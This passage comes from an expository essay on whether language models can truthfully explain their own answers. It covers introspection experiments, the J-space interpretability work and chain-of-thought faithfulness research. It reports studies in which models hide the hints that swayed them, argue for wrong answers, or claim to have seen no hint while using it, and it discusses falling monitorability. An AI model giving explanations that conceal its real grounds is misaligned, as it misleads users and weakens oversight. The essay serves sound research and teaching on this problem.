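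Other tests have found no advantage. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test by Song and colleagues of whether models can report their *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Another model that saw the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature equally well, so the first model had apparently inferred it from the text, as an outside reader would.

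Song and others also compared models' judgments about whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which first appeared in November 2025, tested privileged access to internal computations. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a *target* model:

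- What kinds of input activate a given sparse feature?
- How would the output change if researchers patched in an activation from another input?
- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change if they removed a hint from the prompt?

The researchers knew the right answers because they had run the experiments. They then compared a copy of the target model with other models trained to explain it.

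For the second and third questions, the target was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A trained copy of it correctly predicted the whole result of patching 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. For the hints, the figures were 83% and 58%. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored only 5% on patching and 9% on the hints, so any access it had was of little use until it learned to answer such questions.

The results for sparse features are harder to interpret as self-knowledge. An automatic judge rated explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's features out of 100. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 if the researchers first trained a translation between its activations and those of the 8B model. But Llama 3 8B, an older model from the same family, scored 77. Li and colleagues conclude that the more similar two models' activations are, the better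 one can explain the other.

So the target's advantage over Qwen3-8B probably comes from similarity rather than from being the same model. This may also explain the patching and hint results, where the only other model tested was from a different family. A person's identical twin might be unusually good at explaining that person's choices, but few people would call this privileged access.

Li and colleagues also note that the target stayed fixed while they trained its copy, so the copy explained the model as it was before that training. For the first two kinds of question, the researchers included the feature or activation in the copy's input. The copy learned to interpret something they had extracted, which is useful for studying a network, but a user who asks a model about its last answer has not extracted anything for it to interpret.

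### The same skill with and without a report

None of these experiments explains why one model can report what it has learned and another can't. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for an internal difference between such models. They used the same kind of task as Plunkett and colleagues, with 100 fictitious characters and five hidden weights for each, but fine-tuned models whose parameters are public so that they could examine the models' internals.

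They took two measurements. *Decision performance* is the correlation between the hidden weights and those implied by the model's choices. *Report accuracy*, which they call faithfulness, is the correlation between the weights implied by the model's choices and the weights it reports. They never trained the models on reports. They asked for each report in a separate conversation so that a model couldn't infer its preferences from its earlier answers.

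Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, learned to make good choices before it could describe them accurately. At an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training), its decision performance was 0.82 and its report accuracy was 0.25. By a later checkpoint, more practice at choosing had raised decision performance to 0.92 and had somehow also raised report accuracy to 0.83.

Smaller models in the same family also reached decision performance of about 0.9, but they didn't learn to report. In two of them, reports correlated negatively with choices, so a user would have done better to assume the opposite of what the models reported. The delay may be peculiar to Qwen3. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 4, only the large version learned to report well. In each training run, report accuracy either rose with decision performance or stayed low.

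Atkinson and colleagues then asked where the models stored the preferences. Fine-tuning had added an adapter to each of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers. They removed the adapters one layer after another and watched when the choices and reports changed. The changes came 5–6 layers earlier in the later checkpoint than in the early one, which suggests that the preference information had moved towards the input. They think this information has to be available early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it.

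A further experiment tested this idea by restricting which layers training could change. Qwen3-14B couldn't report its preferences when training could change all 40 of its layers. When the researchers allowed changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate, and its decision performance still reached at least 0.75. When they allowed changes only in later layers, its reports were either unrelated to its choices or tended to reverse them. This is the strongest evidence that location matters, because the researchers chose the location instead of just observing it.

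If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that produce it should overlap with those that produce the choices. To check this, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. They added one adapter to the early checkpoint and the other to the later one, using the same data for both. Every adapter in the final set had decision performance of at least 0.9. Report accuracy was below 0.3 for adapters on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 on the later one.

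For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to the choices and how much it contributed to the reports. If $d$ is the list of scores for choosing and $r$ is the list for reporting, their similarity is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{d \cdot r}{\|d\|\,\|r\|},$$

which is 1 if the two lists have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate group, the scores for both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate group, reporting also peaked there, but choosing peaked at layer 49, as if the model were looking for the preferences in a place where training hadn't put them.

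These scores only estimate the effects of changing a component, so the researchers also ran a direct test. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how well it did the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8–12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The similarity score can't yet show whether an individual model reports reliably, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. All the accurate reporters also came from one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from another, so some other difference between the checkpoints might explain part of the gap between the groups' scores. Across characters within the early checkpoint, Atkinson and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.20, between similarity and report accuracy. They suggest that a model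 with accurate reports but low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences accurately without drawing on them.

Still, the pairs show that much the same competence can exist with or without a report. Where the competence is stored in the network may determine whether the model can report it, at least in this task. A model's failure to explain a correct answer is therefore poor evidence that it used a bad method. Claude could have an excellent method for recognising Piper's style even though what it said about her prose was nonsense, because the method could be stored where the parts that produce explanations can't use it.

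A reliabilist would give both adapters in a pair about the same standing, because they make similarly good choices. An access internalist has to distinguish them, and it may seem arbitrary for justification to depend on whether information sits in layer 38 or layer 49. The internalist can reply that location matters only because it affects what the rest of the network can do. A user could ask the adapter that reports accurately how much Macbeth minds natural light, and correct it if it had learned the wrong preference. With the other adapter, the user would have to infer the learned preference from dozens of choices.

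### What would count against a claim of self-explanation

Atkinson and colleagues' models reported standing preferences, whereas Piper asked Claude why it had just given a particular answer. A model might have accurate information about its general habits and still make up an explanation for a single answer.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied the second kind of report. He added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate at which three language models chose that option by 64–68 percentage points. After each answer, he asked the model why it had chosen the option. Three of the four models he tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

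The explanations are plainly inadequate, but that doesn't show whether the cue influenced them. The model might have made up a justification from the answer alone, or it might have used the cue in producing the explanation without mentioning it. To tell which, a researcher has to look inside the network, and Eftekharizadeh argues that the usual evidence found there is too easy to obtain.

Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, and ablating a component can make any text the network writes less fluent. Patching an activation from one forward pass into another may change the output regardless of what information the activation carries. So each method can give an impressive result even if the network's explanation doesn't depend on the cue's content.

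Eftekharizadeh's remedy is to repeat every test with a control that is as similar as possible but contains no information about the cue. If $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of an intervention aimed at the cue and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the control, only the difference counts:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0).$$

He also requires researchers to fix their methods before they see the final test data, so they can't keep trying new ones until something works. If the effect is no greater than the control's, the claim fails.

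One of his own results shows why the choice of control matters. In one model, he found a direction in the activations that predicted the cue very well. Changing the activations along it had a large effect, clearly larger than for random directions with similar geometry, which many researchers would have accepted as proof. He then shuffled the labels matching cues to questions and used the same procedure to find a new direction. This direction could not represent the actual cues, but it reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

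In the main set of three models, no method passed its control. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, so Eftekharizadeh doesn't treat this as a clear success. He takes a failed test to show only that the claim is "not established" for the route he examined, since the cue could still affect the explanation by another route.

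The work on hidden preferences would benefit from this demanding standard. A researcher could compare one adapter's scores for choosing as Macbeth with another adapter's scores for reporting as Thor. If the similarity were still close to 0.34, the overlap would reflect a general tendency to use the same components for choosing and reporting. If it fell to about 0.08, that would be much stronger evidence that the report on Macbeth drew on weights specific to Macbeth.

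## Which internal representations a model can put into words

Claude 3.5 Haiku used a rough estimate of 36 + 59 to help produce its answer but left the estimate out of its explanation, and the model that Atkinson and colleagues trained described its preferences accurately only once those preferences had moved to earlier layers. Both results suggest that a model can describe only some of the information it uses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the information that Anthropic's Claude models can describe from the information they can only use. They worked out which words each activation tends to make a model write, then tested which tasks depend on those activations.

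### The Jacobian lens

Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, translates the activations at one layer into a list of words:

1. Run the model on a prompt, and pick a layer and a token. Calculate how a tiny change in each activation there would change each activation in the final layer, both at that token and at every later one. Mathematicians call the resulting table of numbers a *Jacobian*.
2. Repeat this across 1,000 prompts of ordinary text and average the tables.
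3. To read the activations in a new prompt, multiply them by the average table. This estimates their typical effect on the final layer.
4. Apply the model's own last step, which turns final-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

If $h_s$ stands for the activations at the chosen layer and token $s$, and $z_u$ for those in the final layer at token $u$, the table for that layer is

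$$J = \underset{\text{prompts},\ s,\ u \geq s}{\text{average}} \ \frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_s}.$$

The averaging matters because an activation can have an unusual effect in a particular prompt. Suppose a prompt about the light switch asks for "on" if the number of presses is odd. An activation that represents oddness would make "on" more likely in that prompt. Across a thousand unrelated prompts, it would not consistently affect "on", but it might often make the word "odd" more likely, so the lens would give "odd".

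In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the middle layers, the lens gave "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped "spider" for "ant". Each word has its own direction in the activations, and the swap exchanges the values along those two directions while leaving everything else unchanged. For example, values of 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant" would become 0.2 and 3. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on a set of 50 such questions.

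### The J-space

The vocabulary contains more tokens than a layer has activations, so with enough of these directions one could build any pattern of activations at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the *J-space* as the set of activations that have the form

$$h = c_1v_1 + c_2v_2 + \dots + c_kv_k, \qquad c_i \geq 0,$$

where each $v_i$ is the direction for one token and $k$ is usually no more than 25. Any real activations then divide into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

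The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. It had meaningful content only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In earlier layers the lens mostly gives noise, and in later layers it mostly gives the next token.

A component that carries little of a representation's variance can still have a large effect on what the model says. To measure this effect, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To represent each item without using the lens, they recorded the activations just before the model replied to a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of such a representation carried only 6–7% of its variance. They then swapped one item for another using either the J-space part or the remainder, scaled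 to the same size.

Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainders did so in 5%. Swapping the remainders while holding the relevant J-space content fixed reduced the 5% to zero. So the remainder seems to affect the model's reports only by changing the J-space.

Some of this difference is built into the method, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's output, so changing them should change what the model says. The results for unspoken steps are more informative because the researchers changed a concept that was not itself the answer. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, or 6% with the J-space content held fixed. The directions that make a model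 likely to say "China" are apparently also the ones it uses when it reasons about China without mentioning it.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a later report can draw on earlier J-space content. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" direction while the model was reading the question, it tended to report lightning, but didn't produce the word earlier in the reply. The model's attention mechanism has many *heads*, which carry information between tokens. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that seemed to specialise in carrying J-space content, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling other heads from the same layers didn't reduce the rate.

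This is fairly good evidence that an internal state can cause a report about it, which a grounded report needs. But this kind of report is limited. When nothing had been implanted and the opening of the reply was prefilled with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely completion was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. The model could evidently name something in its J-space without having access to how it got there.

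### Information that a model uses without naming it

If the J-space contains what a model can report, some tasks should use the same information without going through it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. While the model read the question about each passage, they swapped the passage's language for another in the J-space. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

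| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

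So the model could call the language French and still write in Spanish. The lens gave "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, including those the swap didn't affect. A word in the lens's output may therefore have no effect on the answer, just as a probe can find information that a network doesn't use.

The swap covered only the words of the question, so the model could still have picked up the language from the passage when continuing it. But it could also have done so when naming the language, and in that task its answer followed the swap. The two tasks must therefore depend on different representations of the language, though this experiment doesn't locate the one the model uses to continue the passage.

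In the second experiment, line length barely appeared in the J-space until someone asked for it. A model that continues a text with short lines has to keep track of their length to break the next line in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eleven such texts. When the model just continued them, it broke the lines at about the right point, but the lens gave almost no numbers. When they asked it how long a line was, numbers appeared. For one text, they appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines.

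They also asked the model for the first letter of the number. It answered "F", for "forty-six", and "S" after the swap. Numbers appeared at more positions than before, although the model never had to write one.

The swap's failure to move the line breaks adds little evidence by itself, because the J-space contained hardly any numbers to swap during that task. The main evidence is that the same lens detected numbers during one task but not the other, which makes it unlikely that the lens simply cannot detect line lengths.

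The results for grammar were similar. When a passage led up to an adjective, the model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the researchers asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three points in the same passage. The model also continued a story in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only after someone asked when the story was set.

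A further experiment shows that the reportable representation can misrepresent the other one. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. A probe that distinguished the two languages using only activations outside the J-space hardly moved, although it did move when the model was given real Python code. Across four properties of this kind, the instruction to imagine shifted the probe by no more than about one standard deviation, while a real example shifted it by three to six. A leading question might similarly affect a model's explanation by putting a plausible reason into the J-space without changing the information that produced the answer.

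### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space to find out how much depends on it. At each token, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions over a range of layers, except any that matched one of the ten most likely next tokens. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks.

Five were essentially unaffected, even when the ablation covered the widest range of layers:

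- answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (a test called MMLU)
- picking the odd one out
- finding the answer to a question in a given passage
- judging whether a text is positive or negative
- judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

On seven other tasks, the model did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact. These were decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, answering questions with an unspoken intermediate step, translating, and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks used the same set of maths problems, and the model did much better on them when it could write out its steps.

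Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without the J-space, the model can parse and classify text but can't assemble an abstract description of the context and use it flexibly. That fits most of the tasks, but they also differ in a simpler way. In the five tasks that survived the ablation, the answer is in the prompt or is one of a few fixed labels, while in most of the tasks that failed, the model had to produce an answer of its own. The ablation spared only the most likely next tokens, so it could have damaged the model's plans for what to write a few words later.

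It is hard to tell whether recalling facts needs the J-space. Anthropic's summary of the work lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't need it. The multiple-choice results support this, but the trivia results don't, although both tests ask for facts. Perhaps recognising a fact is automatic and producing one isn't, or perhaps the trivia questions often need an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a new task will use the J-space, and suggest that automatic processing could be defined as whatever doesn't need it. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks bypass the J-space, so only the list of tasks would be informative.

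If a model can still perform a task after J-space ablation, it may normally use the J-space for that task and have a backup that works without it. Still, the five tasks show that a model can answer some questions correctly with most of its reportable content removed.

### Reportable on demand

The line-length result suggests that a model's unreported grounds for an answer are of two kinds. Some are *reportable on demand*, meaning that the model doesn't represent them in words while it works, but a suitable question brings them into the J-space. Others might never be reportable, whatever anyone asks. So when a model gives no reason for an answer, that shows little about whether it could report its grounds if asked.

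In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the line-length result "a neat demonstration" of information passing from an automatic to an accessible form. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory behind the work, which holds that people can report information once the brain has broadcast it widely. Anthropic invited them to comment, and their questions partly prompted some of the experiments.

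It's less clear that the same count passes from one form to the other. The model may use one mechanism to track line length for line breaks and another to count the characters again when someone asks. Its answer of 46 would then be faithful, because it matches where the model breaks lines, but not grounded. Gurnee and colleagues haven't worked out how information gets into the J-space, so both explanations remain possible. A researcher could test them by altering the count that controls the line breaks and checking whether the reported number changes too.

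Even if it is the same count, reporting it is different from reporting that it caused the line break, which is a fact about the model rather than the text. Kelsey Piper was asking about the model when she asked Claude why it had named her. Claude might describe her sentence lengths or punctuation better if she asked about them directly, but even perfectly accurate descriptions wouldn't show which features had led it to her name.

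The steps of a calculation are the best candidates for grounds that a model can't report. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping 42 for 63 made 70 the most likely answer, as it should if the model then adds 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. The model could perhaps report that it reached 21, but not how it calculated it.

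That would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 when it had apparently combined an estimate with a last digit. Dehaene and Naccache point out that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thought and often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limit, but say nobody has documented this well enough yet.

Many other representations look equally hard to report. After excluding sparse features that merely trigger a particular next token, Gurnee and colleagues found that at most about 15% of the remaining features at any layer lined up with the J-space. One feature outside it responds to the first digit of a page range in a citation, but the words the lens gives for it are unrelated to page numbers. However, the line lengths were also absent from the J-space until someone asked for them. To show that a representation is never reportable,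 researchers would have to try many questions, and this study tried only a few.

This distinction matters a good deal to an access internalist. Most internalists accept that a belief can be supported by reasons a person isn't thinking about but could call to mind. A count that the model could bring into the J-space might also qualify, provided that it is the count the model used. An addition that the model cannot bring there, whatever it is asked, would not qualify, though a reliabilist has no reason to treat the two differently.

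### What the lens can miss

Each of the lens's directions belongs to a single token, so it has no direction for a concept whose name takes several tokens. It shows "blackmail" only as "black". In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues try a variant that builds directions for about 12,700 common words from passages that lead up to them. This lets them swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changes the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The variant worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. However, it sometimes gives the final answer at layers where the original lens would show an intermediate step, and someone has to choose its vocabulary beforehand.

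Small numbers are another problem. In one experiment, researchers swapped a concept in the J-space and checked whether the answers to several different questions about it changed to match. They did in 42 of 48 trials with countries, including answers about capitals, languages and continents, but in none of 48 trials with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them there, or somewhere equally reportable, in a format that the directions for number words don't match. The second explanation is plausible, given the evidence that language models represent numbers as positions on circles. But the swap of 42 for 63 did work, so the mismatch can't apply to every number in every task.

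If something doesn't appear in the lens, that is therefore weak evidence that the model can't report it. The line-length experiment avoids this problem better than most, because the numbers do appear in the lens when the question changes.

The lens also gives only a list of words, without showing how they are related. A list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model represents the spider as the reason for the eight. This seriously limits the lens's use in studying explanations, because an explanation has to identify one thing as the reason for another.

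Limited capacity may also prevent full reports. Dehaene and Naccache thought 25 active directions was a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in mind, but they suspected that many of the 25 were aspects of a single idea. Later tests supported this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time across the whole middle band, and one or two at any single layer. If a subtraction draws on hundreds of neurons that each follow a small rule, as Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, a report of this size could not list them all and could at most summarize them accurately.

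Most of these results come from Anthropic's models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic published its code and a demonstration on open models, and invited two further commentaries. One is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. The other is by Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally. According to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

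Informal efforts also include Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which works through a small example on an open model, and *JLence*, a reimplementation for four open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. *JLence*'s checks show that it calculates the Jacobians correctly to within 1–2%, but a correct lens could still give different results on a small model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller models have a J-space as rich as Claude's, and they found that larger Claude models were generally better at holding a concept in the J-space on request.

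## Whether written reasoning gives better grounds

If the steps in a chain of thought produce the answer, people can read part of the grounds for it, which they can never do with a direct answer. Written steps can produce the answer, and some problems seem to require them. But models also write steps that leave out what decided the answer, and sometimes they keep writing steps after the answer has stopped depending on them.

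### Problems that need many steps

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers directly can carry out only a limited number of operations one after another, however long the input is. This limit matters for a long series of shuffles, though not for the light switch, where a network can add up the presses in parallel. Suppose five cards start in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first two cards gives BACDE, moving the last card to the front then gives EBACD, and swapping the third and fifth cards gives EBDCA. The same instructions in a different order would give a different result, so counting them isn't enough.

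With three or four cards, a network can still divide the problem into simpler parts, such as parity, and combine them in a fixed number of layers. With five cards it probably can't. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow series of every length in a single pass. But if the model writes down the order after each shuffle, every pass has only one shuffle to apply. If $s_t$ is the order after $t$ shuffles and $g_t$ is the latest shuffle, then

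$$s_t = g_t(s_{t-1}).$$

According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), one or two layers are then enough.

Li and colleagues also show that $T$ written steps let a transformer compute anything that a logic circuit with $T$ gates can. Each written token records the output of one gate, and later passes look it up. On this account, the content of the tokens matters as well as the extra time they take. That fits an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered directly.

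The gain depends on how many steps the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that for an input of $n$ tokens, a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ adds little, while a number proportional to $n$ lets a transformer imitate any process with finitely many states, including the shuffles. For an input of 1,000 tokens, these are roughly ten steps and a thousand. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in *polynomial time*, the usual theoretical standard for a practical method. These proofs rely on a somewhat idealised attention mechanism. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer needs ever more steps to apply a series of functions as the set of possible inputs to them grows.

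Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, the networks usually scored about 20%, no better than guessing. Networks that wrote out the steps could solve the task. To check whether the steps helped only by giving the networks more to learn from, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back in. These networks still did far worse than the ones that wrote out steps, especially when they had few layers.

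The theorem has limited implications for large models. It rules out a fixed number of layers that would work for series of every length, but Liu and colleagues' earlier result implies that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the length. A model with dozens of layers might therefore follow quite a long series in one pass. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist for the written method, not that a particular model's written steps help produce its answer.

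Measuring what current models can do without writing is more informative. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, gave frontier models over 30,000 questions and allowed no written reasoning. They estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on questions that take a person just over three minutes. If a model reliably solves problems that take people much longer when it can write out its reasoning, the writing is probably helping it solve them. This argument will apply to fewer problems over time, because the length of the questions models can answer without writing has been doubling roughly every year.

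When researchers ablated the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. For example, if someone has 4 boxes of 17 pens and gives away 7 pens, a model that directly answers how many are left has to hold 68 in its activations to reach 61, whereas a model that has written "4 × 17 = 68" can read the 68 back.

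The result supports the view that written steps carry information the model needs, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret because the ablation spared the most likely next tokens. It would probably have left 68 intact when the model was about to write "68", but could have removed it when the model was only using 68 on the way to its answer.

### Hints that models don't mention

Written steps can affect an answer and still give a misleading account of it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on them, and they disclose every critical cause. This is more demanding than the faithful reports discussed earlier, which only had to match the model's behaviour. (They also ask for sound reasoning, but less strictly, because a model may accurately write out a bad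 argument that it really used.)

The best-known tests give a model a hint and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always the same letter. The models often picked that letter, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' written steps never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, the models argued for that answer in detail.

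Later models trained specifically to reason at length also often leave out what influenced their answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence of completeness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question but used the hint anyway.

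Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The share of chains that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of those that came from a user's suggestion.

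These rates depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's experiments, but 59% in another study that Barez and colleagues cite. On a set of logic puzzles, according to Young, it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The scoring method also matters. Three automatic classifiers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same chains of thought. So describing a model as 40% faithful makes little sense without naming the test.

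Users also often see only the final answer and a short explanation, without the longer reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained words acknowledging the hint, but only 28.6% of the answer texts did. A keyword search can't show that the model recognised the hint's influence, since the model might mention a hint only to dismiss it. Still, the gap suggests that the explanation a user sees can be much less complete than the reasoning behind it.

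Newer models' written reasoning won't necessarily be more revealing. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which training that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10–14 points without reducing accuracy. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability, or how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't easily compare such changes across companies. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness differently.

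### Shoppers and stockings

People also leave out influences when they explain their choices. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked directly.

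The main criticism is that the shoppers may have given their real reasons. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that people in this situation probably examine the items one after another, comparing each with the best so far. If a shopper tends to switch when the next pair seems at least as good, the last pair has an advantage. Its position makes it seem better, and the shopper chooses it because it seems better. She is right that she judged by quality, although she doesn't know what affected her judgment.

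This seems a fair objection to the claim that the shoppers invented their reasons, but it doesn't make their explanations adequate. There was no difference in quality, and a shopper who had known about the effect of position would have had good reason to distrust her impression.

Another objection draws on Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's 1980 argument that people describe their thoughts more accurately while doing a task than when someone later asks them to explain themselves. A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than like the shoppers' answers, because the model writes it before it answers. That is some reason to trust it more than Claude's account of its addition, which came afterwards. But the comparison is imperfect, because most of a model's computation happens within each forward pass and never appears in the text.

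### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise an objection to the hint tests that resembles Newell and Shanks's. A hint may change the steps a model writes, and those steps may then lead it to the answer. The written reasoning is incomplete because it doesn't mention the hint, but its steps could still be real grounds for the answer.

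One way to test this is to separate the hint from the chain it produced. Let $x$ be the question without the hint, $c$ the chain the model writes for it, and $c_h$ the chain it writes when the hint is present. If $h$ is the answer that the hint suggests, the part of the hint's effect that passes through the written steps is

$$P(h \mid x, c_h) - P(h \mid x, c).$$

Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 10% of the time after reasoning it wrote without the hint, and 60% of the time after reading reasoning it wrote with the hint, once the hint has been removed. The written steps then account for 50 percentage points of the hint's effect. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning that never mentioned a hint could carry part of its influence.

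They also ran other tests on chains that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20% of the chains in many of their experiments, and for 60% in one, so those chains were affecting the answer even though they left out the hint. But the answer usually stayed the same without the chain, which would be surprising if written steps were normally the grounds for the answer.

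In a second test, researchers trained the model to forget the content of a single step and checked whether its direct answer changed. For one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the answer changed for at least half of the chains they could test. In those cases, the information in the step must have affected the answer, but this doesn't show that writing the step down had any effect, because the model was answering without a chain.

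Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that models would mention hints more often if they could write more. They had each model write many chains for the same question and calculated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this probability was close to 0.9 for Google's Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two models, and extra chains made little difference for hints in metadata or visual patterns.

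The figure of 0.9 sounds more reassuring than it is. If each chain independently has a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one out of 16 does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.134)^{16} \approx 0.9.$$

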